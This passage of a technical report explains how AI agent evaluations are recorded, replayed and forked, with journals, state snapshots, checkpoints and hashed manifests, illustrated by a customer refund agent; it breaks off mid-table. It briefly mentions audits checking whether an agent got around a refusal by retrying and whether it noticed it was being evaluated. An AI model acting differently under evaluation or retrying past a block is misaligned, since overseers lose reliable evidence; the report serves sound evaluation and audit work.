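# Deterministic replay, forking and cryptographic manifests for reproducible evaluation of AI agents

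## What it means to replay or fork an agent's evaluation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to search files, query databases, run code or make payments, and feeds the results into the model's next answer. An evaluation gives the agent a task and scores what it did. Repeating an evaluation is harder than repeating an ordinary software test because the model samples its answers, the tools read data that changes, and each step depends on earlier ones. To address this, engineers have borrowed a technique from business software and debuggers. They record everything the program receives from outside, then supply the recording instead of live inputs when they run it again. Replaying an evaluation uses the whole recording, while forking it uses the recording up to a chosen point and then lets the agent act afresh. A cryptographic manifest lists every file and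 version involved, with a fingerprint for each, so that other people can check that they have the same recording.

### The parts of a run

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an evaluation. A task has defined inputs and success criteria. A grader is the logic that scores an attempt. The transcript is the complete record of the attempt, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. The transcript can contradict the outcome, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial", but this report uses the word *run* to mean one attempt by an agent at one task, from the starting state to the final score.

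For example, a customer might tell a customer-service agent that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken and ask for a refund. The agent's program has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds, and its environment is the shop's order database and a payment service. If nothing goes wrong, the program makes five external calls.

| Crossing | The program sends | The program receives |
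|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | Instructions, tool list, customer's message | A request to look up order 1182 |
| 2. Order lookup | The order number, to the database | One kettle, 40 dollars, delivered on Monday |
| 3. Model call | The conversation so far, with the order record | A request to refund 40 dollars |
| 4. Refund | The amount and order number, to the payment service | A confirmation; the database now shows a refund |
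| 5. Closing message | The conversation so far, to the model | A message telling the customer about the refund |

A *boundary* is a point where the program receives something it cannot compute itself, such as a model answer, a tool result, the time or a random number. Between boundaries, ordinary code assembles prompts, interprets the model's answers and checks whether to stop. Given the same inputs, this code does the same thing each time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), which presents a record-and-replay tool for agents, defines boundaries slightly differently, as model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, which select the step to run next.

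After the fifth crossing, the grader checks the database for a single refund of 40 dollars against order 1182. Real graders often check more. In an example refund task from Anthropic, the agent must also verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 dollars or less and finish within ten turns, and a second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. A language-model grader makes its own model calls, so its verdict can vary too.

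A one-word difference in the model's first answer can change every later step and make the run fail, even though nobody altered the agent or the task. In the good run, the model gave "order" as the field to search by. This time it writes "customer", so the lookup tool returns the customer's three latest orders, the newest of which is for a 15-dollar mug. The model's second answer requests a refund for the mug, the payment service pays it, and the closing message confirms the wrong sum.

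Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund dispute as its example, write the mechanism as a loop. At round $r$ the agent has a state $S_r$, made up of the user's goal, the conversation, any retrieved material, the available tools and the environment $E_r$. The model produces an output $Y_r$, the program parses it into an action $A_r = \mathrm{Parse}(Y_r)$, and the environment returns an observation $O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$. Then

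$$S_{r+1} = \mathrm{Update}(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r).$$

The output $Y_r$ is a random draw whose probabilities depend on $S_r$. A changed word in $Y_1$ enters $S_2$ as text in the conversation, as a different action and as a different observation, so the model draws $Y_2$ from a different probability distribution. The environment alone can also make two runs diverge, for instance if someone edits the order record between them.

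Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues that automated tests grade. They used three models, two programs for running the models as agents, and two temperature settings, with ten runs of every task in each combination. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes random sampling, because the software that serves models introduces small numerical differences.

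### What has to be saved

The *journal* is the ordered, append-only record of a run's events, so existing entries are never changed. For the refund, it holds at least the request and the reply at each of the five crossings. The journal shows what the agent received and did, but it doesn't provide a working order database in which another agent could act. That requires a *state snapshot*, a saved copy of the environment and running processes from which execution can continue. A snapshot from just after the lookup would contain the database with order 1182 not yet refunded, the agent's program with the conversation in memory, and the current position of any random-number generator.

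The rules of the test also need to be saved. If someone raises the refund limit from 100 dollars to 500 between two runs, or rewords the instruction about damaged goods, the two agents take different tests even if the database is the same. A *contract snapshot* is a frozen, versioned copy of a run's rules: prompts, tool definitions, permissions, budgets, stopping rule and grader.

The term "contract snapshot" has no standard meaning, and related work uses "contract" in other ways. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent runtime called ActiveGraph with a "determinism contract", which requires programmers to keep code that reacts to events from reading the clock or drawing random numbers directly. Otherwise, a replay will come out differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses the word for guarantees about retries and recovery. A contract snapshot is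 most similar to the "replay specification" in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which identifies the case, model, prompt, tool definitions, parser, stopping rule and environment state. The definition used here leaves the environment to the state snapshot, so that one contract can cover hundreds of tasks with different starting databases.

A *manifest* is a file that lists every component of a run with its version and *digest*. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and it changes if the input changes. The refund run's manifest would name the model version and give digests for the journal, the database snapshot and the contract snapshot. *Pollard* (2026) is a system for controlling and replaying agents. Its manifests include code commits, database versions, model identifiers, request settings, limits and the reason each run ended.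 Its developers publish digests of the manifest sets but keep licensed prompts and provider transcripts private.

### Replay, rerun and fork

*Replaying* a run means running or reconstructing it with recorded results in place of live ones. In a full replay of the refund, the agent's program starts from the beginning and builds its first prompt. The replay software then returns the stored lookup request, the stored order record, and so on to the closing message, without running a model or transferring any money. Chawla and Koul replayed six small recorded incidents 20 times each without a live crossing or a mismatch. They used simulated models, so the result confirms that the replay mechanism works but doesn't show how well it would capture runs with a commercial model.

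A *divergence* is the first point at which a replay requests or produces something different from the journal. Suppose a programmer has since changed how the code copies the order record into the prompt. The request at the third crossing no longer matches the journal, so the replay diverges there.

Replaying or forking an evaluation doesn't require the live model to be deterministic. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, instead requires a fixed starting point, code that behaves the same way on the same inputs, and a recording of every outside result that affects the state.

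A *rerun* is a new attempt at the same task with live model and tool calls, so it gives a new sample of the agent's behaviour. The difference between a rerun and a replay matters most when interpreting a success rate. Suppose the agent handles the kettle correctly in seven attempts out of ten. Replaying any one of those ten attempts will give the same result every time, so only reruns can estimate the success rate. *Pollard* classes fresh runs on hosted models as "new stochastic experiments", and Nakajima writes that determinism in ActiveGraph is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible".

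Other authors use these terms differently. Khatchadourian uses "replay" for a repeated execution that the experimenter then compares with earlier records, which is a rerun in this report's terms. Nakajima's later paper, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), lists seven claims that the word can refer to, from identical bytes in a file to an outside world that matches the record. When a paper reports perfect replay, it is worth checking whether the experimenters called the model at all.

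A *fork* is a new run that shares another run's history up to a chosen point and then continues separately. The shared part is the *prefix* and the newly executed part is the *continuation*. If an experimenter forks the refund run after the lookup, two different models can each continue from the same message, the same order record and the same untouched database. If the models had instead run separately from the start, one might have searched by customer and received the mug. Forking also saves money. According to Nakajima, an experimenter who uses ActiveGraph to fork a 200-step run and change a setting at step 150 pays for model calls only from step 150 onward. Forking after the refund needs more care, since restoring the database does not bring back money that a real payment service has sent.

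### Where the techniques come from

Martin Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) describes business software that stores every change as an event, so that a program can discard its current state and rebuild it, or reconstruct its state on a past date. Replay is harder when an event depends on outside data. If an event used the exchange rate of 5 December, the program needs that same rate when it processes the event again on 20 December. One of Fowler's remedies was a gateway, a wrapper around the external system that saves its responses and returns them during replay. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones et al., 2017) presents rr, which Mozilla developers began as a way to debug programs such as Firefox. rr uses a similar method at a much lower level, between a program and the operating system's kernel. It records the results of system calls and the timing of interruptions,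 then re-executes the program's own instructions. On important workloads with little parallel computation, recording and replay each slowed the program by less than a factor of two.

Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal and Azure Durable Task, applied the idea to long business processes. After a crash, the engine reads its history, reuses the results of finished steps and continues. Jarmak explains that this requires workflow code to make the same decisions whenever it reads the same history, and a stray clock reading can change those decisions. Developers applied these methods to language-model agents in 2025 and 2026. In *Get Experience from Practice*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded how users carried out tasks so that agents could reuse the experience, but did not aim for bit-perfect replay. ActiveGraph introduced event sourcing and forks in May 2026. In September, Chronicle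 adapted Temporal's practice of testing changed workflow code against an old history.

### Two reasons to record a run

One reason to replay an evaluation is to let other people check a reported result. If a laboratory reports that its agent passed the refund task, a second group can compare the digests, replay the journal and apply the grader to the final database. It might discover that the grader accepted a refund of the wrong amount. The group doesn't need access to the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. But replaying a run doesn't show whether its score was typical or lucky. Over ten runs, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks. If its developers had published only the 32.4%, a faithful replay would have reproduced that figure exactly.

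The other reason is to find out what caused a difference between runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone is weak evidence of this, because a reader can see that an error came before a failure but not whether the run would have failed without it. They propose restoring the state from the middle of the run, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the same agent continue. Suppose a second refund run ended in a refusal, and a reviewer blames an old note about a clearance sale from earlier in the conversation. The experimenter would restore the state just before the refusal and run several continuations with the note and several without it. If refusals are equally common in both groups, the note probably didn't cause the refusal.

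Few researchers work this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper that restored a working mid-run state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. A fork alone is also not conclusive. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines a fork as a change to one declared factor from a frozen state, and still requires the experimenter to declare controls, repeats and possible confounders.

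The restored state also has to be the right one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask for a *replay certificate*, a measured rate at which continuations from the restored state agree with the original continuation. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show that a small omission can matter a lot. They re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the record on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 runs matched. Most of the difference was in the printed output. On database changes and test results alone, it fell from 26 runs to four, with one further case undetermined.

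## Deciding what has to be reproducible

Whether a replay matches its record depends on what the experimenter compares, as Liu and Lu's mismatches in printed output showed. Experimenters have to choose what to compare before the first run, because that choice determines what the recorder has to save. Some of this data can't be recovered later. For example, if the recorder doesn't save the refund limit in force on Monday, analysts can't later determine whether a lower limit would have stopped the payment.

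### Seven meanings of "replay"

Nakajima separates seven assertions that people may be making when they report that a run replays. The table applies each to the refund run.

| Assertion | What it means | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file is identical | The journal's digest matches the published one |
| Trace | The same events are present in the same order | All five requests and replies appear in sequence |
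| Projection | Applying the events in turn gives the same selected state | The rebuilt order record shows one refund of 40 dollars |
| Path | The sequence of model calls, tool calls and actions is the same | The agent looks up the order, then pays the refund |
| Decision | The conclusion about the task is the same | The agent grants the refund |
| Execution | The program runs again on recorded results, with no live calls | The program reaches the closing message without contacting the model or the payment service |
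| Environment | The outside world matches the world that the record describes | The payment service's ledger shows one refund of 40 dollars |

One assertion can hold while another fails. If a colleague exports the journal again and the software writes each entry's fields in a different order, the digest changes and the byte assertion fails, even though every event is still there. Suppose instead that the recorder crashed before saving the payment service's reply. A copy of that journal can match the original byte for byte, but a replay will stop at the fourth crossing because it has no confirmation to return.

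Projection is the assertion closest to Fowler's event sourcing. The software starts from an initial state $S_0$ and applies the events of a log $L$ one at a time, using a function called evolve:

$$\mathrm{project}(L) = \mathrm{fold}(\mathrm{evolve}, S_0, L).$$

If the log is fixed and evolve has no outside inputs, the result is always the same. Nakajima calls this the trivial base case, since it doesn't depend on whether the log is complete. It is harder to get the same result by running the program again. For example, if two pieces of code react to a refund, and one sets the order's status to "refunded" while the other sets it to "closed", the final status depends on which runs last. Nakajima built two such conflicting writers and got a different final state by reversing their running order. A system that always uses the same running order will pass its replay tests until someone changes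 the queue or runs the code in parallel. Nakajima's earlier paper described a successful strict replay as "a proof that the run is reproducible". The later paper keeps that claim for rebuilding state from a fixed log, and sets separate conditions for re-executing the program.

Agents often reach the same decision through different sequences of tool calls. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented financial cases with data-quality problems. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a negative trade price, every run ended in "quarantine", but only one of the three called the tool that alerts a human.

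Recording more detail reveals more variation. In Khatchadourian's later *DFAH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted 100 cases three times. On average, 94–95% of the runs of a case shared its most common decision, and 67–69% shared its most common sequence of tool names. When the comparison included the inputs and results of each call, agreement fell to 45–52%. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem every time, but one run searched the repair history with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. The strict comparison also counts harmless rewording, such as a different free-text reason for escalating, so it overstates how often the runs differed in substance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents on two other benchmarks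 were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

Runs can also follow the same tool sequence and end differently. In eight runs of another of Khatchadourian's cases, Qwen 2.5 7B called the same five tools in the same order, but the recorded decision was "quarantine" seven times and "auto-fix" once. Some of those seven may be parsing failures, because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. In the mistaken mug refund, the agent called the lookup tool and then the refund tool, as in the good run, but paid the wrong sum.

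Records can agree perfectly and still be incomplete. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the shortened records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tool names detected the deletions in half of the runs, and a comparison with a separate log from the code that executes the tools detected them in all of the runs. An experimenter who makes claims about the path therefore needs a second record from the code that executes the tools.

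When a run changes something that nobody can restore, a replay can reproduce the execution without restoring the environment. A full replay of the refund satisfies the execution assertion. But if an experimenter forks the run just after the lookup, the new journal contains no refund, even though the real payment service's ledger still records one. Checking the environment assertion therefore requires evidence from outside the journal.

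### Grading the evidence in a journal

Nakajima also defines five grades for the evidence in a log. An *observed* log contains some trace or result, such as a transcript of the refund conversation, and permits only inspection. An *envelope* log must also contain a faithful record of the call that started the agent and of its completion. With that record, an experimenter can play back the recorded output or fork from before the agent started.

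The *boundary* grade also requires that every outside action went through the recorder, that every request has a known outcome, and that a trial reconstruction left no unexplained difference. In the refund run, each of the five crossings would need a request and a reply. An experimenter can then re-execute the program on the recorded results and fork between crossings. A *checkpointed* log adds a saved checkpoint from which the run can resume. A *native* log adds evidence that the agent ran in the event-sourced runtime itself, so the experimenter can also use that runtime's replay, fork and comparison functions.

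Nakajima's software works out the grade from the events in a log and ignores any label on it. An event with "verification" in its name counts only if it is of a recognised type and contains an explicit pass or fail. Under these rules, the software graded all 5,540 archived logs as "observed". Of those runs, 4,919 had passed a separate byte check, but this didn't raise their grades because the logs contained no evidence of the check.

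A later event can lower a journal's grade. Suppose the refund journal is graded boundary on Monday. On Tuesday the payment service reports that its confirmation was wrong and the payment's status is unknown, and the recorder appends a warning. Monday's entries are unchanged, but the journal is now graded envelope because the warning gives a reason to distrust one of the recorded results. A grade reflects the evidence in the journal at a particular length, so an experimenter should note that length and check for new entries before continuing a run.

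### What a counterfactual replay requires

Some questions call for a changed replay instead of a faithful one. Would the agent still have paid if the refund limit had been 30 dollars? Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, calls this *counterfactual replay*: running a recorded decision again with a condition altered. The condition might be the agent's permissions, the policy, what a monitoring system can see, or cues that suggest to the agent that it is in a test. Such a replay is well defined only if the record supplies six things:

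1. the exact model, with its version or checkpoint
2. the full input, the tool definitions and any relevant memory or policy state
3. the random seed or sampling settings, or acknowledged limits on how much the results may vary
4. what the monitor could see
5. the permissions and policy in force
6. enough information about the environment and the tools' side effects to re-create the decision point

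The monitor's view and the permissions are on the list because an experimenter can't alter a condition whose original value is unknown.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) derives similar requirements from the statistics needed to estimate which step caused an outcome. It distinguishes a record that lets someone recover the sequence of steps from one that lets them change a step while holding the rest of the run at its original randomness. Most monitoring tools already provide the first. The second needs, among other things, a record of how the program derived the randomness for each step, which takes no extra work to design in but is impossible to add afterwards. Mahale also requires a rule for computing the outcome that makes no model calls, because a grader's own variation would otherwise mix with the effect of the changed step. The refund grader that counts payments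 would qualify, but the language model that judges empathy would not.

Solozobov's preconditions belong to a broader measure called *reconstructability*, the extent to which saved evidence allows someone to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. It covers eight properties: the actions, the permissions, the monitor's view, the policy state, who was responsible, whether counterfactual replay is possible, whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim, and signs that the agent knew it was under evaluation. Each property $p$ has a fixed set $R_p$ of required pieces of evidence, and its score is the fraction present:

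$$r_p = \frac{|\mathrm{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}.$$

Permissions, for instance, require four pieces: the requested action, the verdict, the rule applied, and the person or role whose authority the agent used. A refund journal that lacks only the last piece scores 0.75. A claim's main score is the lowest $r_p$ among the properties it depends on, so thousands of logged tool calls can't compensate for a missing policy version. Solozobov chose the required pieces without testing them against other reviewers' judgement.

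Solozobov's released software is simpler. It scores each of twelve fields 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages the scores. A public coding-agent trace and a public web-research trace each scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, scored 0.667, and a hand-made example scored 0.833. In a separate pair of invented billing records, adding an exact model digest, a description of the scorer, a named monitor and its scores raised the score from 0.542 to 0.667.

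None of these records met the preconditions for counterfactual replay, but the software checks only for the model version, notes on policy and counterfactuals, and a reference that leads back to the run. No record could have passed the check on notes, because the software never gives them full marks. The three real records also failed the first precondition, because none identified the exact model version.

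### Matching the record to the purpose

Debugging mainly requires reproducing the execution, so that the failed run reaches the same error again. *Repair or Resample?* limits its replay guarantee to boundary results, the messages that agents see, the program's logical state, its control decisions and the order of events. It excludes network delays and the exact interleaving of threads, so a fault that appears only when the payment service takes 30 seconds to reply may not recur in the replay. A programmer who wants to change a step partway through also needs the exact state at that step. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool for such changes that reports how often replayed actions match the originals, but doesn't guarantee that they always will.

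*Re-scoring* means applying a new or corrected grader to saved runs. Inspect has a command that does this without running the agent again and, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, keeps the old scores beside the new ones by default. Re-scoring can correct a published result. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined airline customer-service tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, so it had scored only 51% of the general agent's runs, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded those remaining runs from their saved actions, the two agents tied.

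The saved actions needed cleaning first, because the grader had run the reference solution in the agent's own environment to work out the correct final state. This added the grader's actions to the agent's list in 68% of 2,334 records. Among records whose reference solution had at least two relevant actions, replaying the stored list reproduced the original score 70% of the time, and 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. New grading code can also introduce errors. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, an updated grader misread the format of four files and rebuilt their environments without the simulated customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed a result.

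The assertion needed for re-scoring depends on what the grader checks. If the grader only counts refunds in the final database, projection is enough, but if it also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity before paying, it needs the trace.

An audit is meant to establish whether the agent followed the rules and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) allows three verdicts on each rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record is insufficient to decide. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 30 dollars. If the journal has no field for approvals, every such refund gets the third verdict, however many other events the journal contains. Blocked attempts and retries also matter, because an agent whose refund succeeds on the second try may have got around a refusal.

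The law offers little guidance on what to keep. According to Mahale, the EU's AI Act has given people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions since August 2026, but its logging duty for the systems behind those decisions doesn't apply until December 2027. Even then, the Act sets no minimum log content for most high-risk uses. It requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, so the log may be gone before an auditor asks for it.

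To compare two agents, an experimenter needs to start both from the same environment. The agents don't have to follow the recorded path after the fork, because the experiment measures any differences that arise there.

| Purpose | Assertion needed | Least that must be saved |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Execution | The starting state, code and configuration, and every boundary result in order; to change a step, also the state just before it and the six preconditions for counterfactual replay |
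| Re-scoring | Projection for a grader that reads only the final state; trace for one that reads the conversation or actions | The final state or the events that rebuild it; for a trace, every message and action, marked with who produced it; the versions of the old and new graders |
| Audit | Trace, plus byte to detect alterations; environment if the audit covers real payments or messages | Every action with its inputs, result, permission and approval; blocked attempts and retries; the rules in force; digests of the files; outside records of any real payments or messages |
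| Comparison of agents | Environment at the starting point; execution for any shared prefix | The state snapshot, the contract snapshot, the journal up to the fork, and each agent's model version and settings |

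## Recording the run in an append-only journal

How well a journal serves any of these purposes depends on its format and on where the recorder captures the boundaries.

### The journal of one run

Each event in Nakajima's ActiveGraph has an identifier, a type, its content, the actor that produced it, a pointer to the event that caused it, and a timestamp. Nakajima's later paper on replay adds the run and a sequence number. The table shows a journal of the refund run with most of these fields and a digest of each entry's content. The digests are invented and short. A real digest from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

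| No. | Identifier | Cause | Actor | Entry | Content | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r7-a | none | Test runner | Start | Customer's message, digest of the contract snapshot | 4e1a |
| 2 | r7-b | r7-a | Agent's program | Request: model | Instructions, tool list, customer's message | 90c7 |
| 3 | r7-c | r7-b | Model | Outcome: model | Look up order 1182 | d35f |
| 4 | r7-d | r7-c | Agent's program | Request: lookup | Order 1182 | 17b2 |
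| 5 | r7-e | r7-d | Order database | Outcome: lookup | One kettle, 40 dollars, delivered on Monday | a8e0 |
| 6 | r7-f | r7-e | Agent's program | Request: model | Conversation so far, with the order record | 62d9 |
| 7 | r7-g | r7-f | Model | Outcome: model | Refund 40 dollars | f41c |
| 8 | r7-h | r7-g | Agent's program | Request: refund | 40 dollars, order 1182, operation key K1 | 0b76 |
| 9 | r7-i | r7-h | Payment service | Outcome: refund | Confirmed | c593 |
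| 10 | r7-j | r7-i | Agent's program | Request: model | Conversation so far, with the confirmation | 38ea |
| 11 | r7-k | r7-j | Model | Outcome: model | Closing message | 7d04 |
| 12 | r7-l | r7-k | Grader | Score | One refund of 40 dollars: pass | e26b |

The sequence number gives an entry's position and exposes gaps. The cause links a reply to its request, which matters when an agent has several calls open and the replies come back out of order. The identifier lets software recognise an entry that arrives twice. Nakajima's software applies such an entry only once, but still reports the duplicate as a fault when someone wants to fork the run.

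The digests also help to save space. Each model request repeats the whole conversation, so entries 2, 6 and 10 overlap. If each of $n$ turns adds $m$ tokens, full copies of the requests take up

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 100 turns that is 5,050$m$, although the conversation itself is only 100$m$ long. A recorder can instead store each message once and refer to it by its digest. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, storing repeated messages once and using better compression made Inspect's logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks.

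### Writing the request before the call

Requests and outcomes need separate entries because a program can crash between them. Suppose the refund program sends the payment and then crashes. If the recorder writes one combined entry after each call finishes, the journal ends at the model's decision to refund, as it would if the program had crashed before contacting the payment service. Recording the request first leaves it in the journal as entry 8, so whoever restarts the program knows that a payment may have gone out.

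The journal still can't show whether the payment succeeded. Jarmak recommends saving an operation identity with the request, such as the key K1 in entry 8, so that a restarted program can retry under it. The payment service must then return its earlier result, reach the same final state, or require someone to reconcile the two records. Forking between a request and its outcome carries the same uncertainty into the new run.

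In Nakajima's model, an outcome is committed, failed or unknown, and each request may have only one final outcome. The agent's code can request a refund but can't write the outcome, so it can't certify its own success. A "failed" outcome doesn't prove that nothing happened, since a remote service can change some of its data before it reports an error.

Writing the request first helps only if the entry reaches permanent storage before the call begins. Stately's *The event log* documents two ways to save the journal of an agent built as a state machine. In the first, the software waits for all earlier entries to reach storage before each model call, and stops the run if a write fails. In the second, it passes each entry to the programmer's code and continues without waiting, so a crash can lose entries. Stately's journal has no separate request entries, so after a crash it would show that the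 program had reached the refund step, but not whether it had sent the request.

### State as a fold over events

Projection applies the journal one entry at a time, so the state after entry $n$ is

$$S_n = \mathrm{evolve}(S_{n-1}, e_n).$$

In the refund run, $S_0$ contains an empty conversation and no refund. Entry 5 adds the order record to the conversation, entry 8 adds a pending refund, and entry 9 marks it as paid. To see what information the program had just before it requested the refund, an analyst applies only the first seven entries.

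Recorders differ in how much they leave for `evolve` to compute. Stately records only external inputs, because replay regenerates the program's internal events and would apply them twice if they were also recorded. ActiveGraph also records internal steps, such as the creation of an object. Its demonstration run has 671 events for 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A journal of external inputs alone takes less space, but rebuilding the state from it requires the same version of the program.

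Stately saves a digest of the state with each entry. During replay, it compares each digest with that of the replayed state and stops with an error at the first mismatch. This comparison can't detect a missing final entry or an altered entry that produces the same state. Stately advises programmers to compare the replayed result with the live one as well.

Rebuilding a state from the start means applying every earlier entry. A *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the state at one point, shortens this. With a checkpoint every $k$ entries, software applies fewer than $k$ entries to rebuild any state. The time saved is negligible for a run of twelve entries, but checkpoints become useful when journals are very long or when the run also changes files that the journal can't rebuild.

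Inspect's checkpoints cover both cases. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, each one contains the agent's state, chosen files from its sandbox (the isolated environment in which its tools run) and the event history. By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, after the current turn ends. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect on a platform called Hawk, which saves a checkpoint every ten minutes if the user turns checkpoints on. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* recommends the longest interval that keeps the lost work acceptable, because storage grows with the number of samples, the number of checkpoints and the size of each checkpoint. With full copies, 500 runs with 20 checkpoints of 50 megabytes each would need 500 gigabytes. Inspect's default method usually needs much less because it stores only the changes since the previous checkpoint.

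Inspect deletes its checkpoints when an evaluation succeeds, unless the user asks to keep them. An experimenter can then recompute the program's state from the journal, but not the sandbox files, so anyone who plans to fork successful runs should keep the checkpoints.

### Where to capture the boundaries

A recorder can capture boundaries in the agent's own code, in the framework that runs the agent, or on the network.

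Chronicle records boundary crossings through annotations in the code. A programmer adds one line to each function that crosses a boundary, and Chronicle saves the function's input and output. This takes only 23 microseconds per crossing and records values in the form that the program uses. But a call without an annotation leaves no entry and runs live during a replay. Chronicle can also miss a clock or database read inside an annotated function. Chawla and Koul add that Chronicle saves a streamed reply only in its assembled form and doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel.

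Framework hooks capture calls without changes to each function, but they miss any call that bypasses the framework. A framework's log can also differ from what the framework sent. The Valen Team's *Roller* (2026), which presents software for collecting agent runs, explains that frameworks summarise long conversations, drop old tool results and insert instructions, so a log may contain text that the model never received. The team tested 196 combinations of agent framework, model and reasoning level, and found eight in which the outgoing requests contradicted the chosen level. In one, the experimenter asked for low reasoning effort, but all three requests specified high. The agent passed the task, so its score did not reveal the error. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the sampling settings the experimenter requested and those the program sent.

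A network proxy sits between the agent and the services it calls, so it captures requests as sent. *WAREX* (2025), which tests web agents under unreliable network conditions, uses a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic. It routes traffic to the proxy through environment variables for Python programs, a browser setting for agents that control a browser, and Linux firewall rules to capture all of the machine's traffic. A proxy can't record anything that stays on the machine, including clock readings, random numbers and local file access.

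Network traffic is also harder to interpret, because one model call can produce several attempts when the program retries. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that captures both model calls and network traffic. Earlier versions counted some calls twice, and the current one gives all attempts at a call the same identifier. Another early fault changed the runs themselves. The recorder read each streamed reply in full to measure its size, so the agent received nothing until the stream had ended.

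| Source of trouble | Code annotations | Framework hooks | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks and local randomness | Missed unless the programmer marks the function that reads them | Missed unless the framework supplies the values | Missed |
| Streaming | Chronicle keeps the assembled reply and loses the timing of its pieces | Varies; NovaFabric drops and counts a record that arrives after recording ends | Captured in pieces that someone must reassemble |
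| Parallel calls | Not captured by Chronicle | Captured if the framework identifies each call | Captured, but hard to match to the agent's steps |
| Unmarked calls | Missed | Missed if they bypass the framework | Captured if they use the network and pass through the proxy |

For an evaluation that others will replay, it makes sense to combine hooks or annotations, which identify the agent's steps, with a proxy that confirms what was sent. Clocks and random numbers need separate treatment. If the refund program checked whether the kettle was within a 30-day return period, it would need the current date, and the recorder would have to log it. Under ActiveGraph's determinism contract, code takes the time from a recorded event and gets new identifiers from the runtime's own generator.

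The experimenter must also decide what happens when recording fails. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue and notes the lost entries in a separate file, which suits a business whose customer is waiting for the agent. In an evaluation, it is usually better to stop the run, as Stately's first method does, because repeating it is less trouble than discovering later that it can't be replayed.

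### What Inspect stores

Inspect writes one log per evaluation task, with the configuration, the results and a list of events for each sample. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a model event contains the input messages, available tools, settings, output, retries and errors, and a tool event contains the arguments and result. Other events record approvals, scores and changes to the agent's state. Inspect puts a request and its outcome in the same event, with start and completion times. A single event is easier to read than two entries, but a strictly append-only file can't hold the complete event until the call has finished.

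Inspect's default logs omit some of the data needed for replay. Unless the user turns on full logging, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. It also cuts the recorded input and output of sandbox commands to 100 lines. If a tool runs a command that prints 500 lines and then returns the number of errors in them, the log contains that number but only 100 of the lines.

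Software bugs can make a log differ from the run it records. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect reports that logged model inputs and outputs used to change if the agent later edited a message in place, so a reader could have seen a prompt that the model never received. The developers fixed this on 25 October 2026. Earlier that month, they had fixed state changes that replayed incorrectly. Experimenters should therefore record the Inspect version along with the log.

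If someone later edits a score by hand, Inspect adds the correction, with its author and reason, to the score's append-only history. The file itself isn't append-only, because the user can save the edited version over the original.

### When two things happen at once

The refund agent does one thing at a time. Other agents call several tools at once, or have several pieces of code that react to the same event, so the result can depend on which finishes first. Checking for overlapping writes easily finds Nakajima's two conflicting writers, which both set the same value, but it misses a second counterexample.

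It has three pieces of code. "Left" and "right" both react to a start event; "left" emits the signal left-ready, "right" emits right-ready, and neither writes any facts. The third, the observer, reacts to left-ready by checking whether right-ready has already arrived. It writes 0 for no or 1 for yes in a field called observed-right, which no other code writes to.

| Step | Left-ready comes first | Right-ready comes first |
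|---|---|---|
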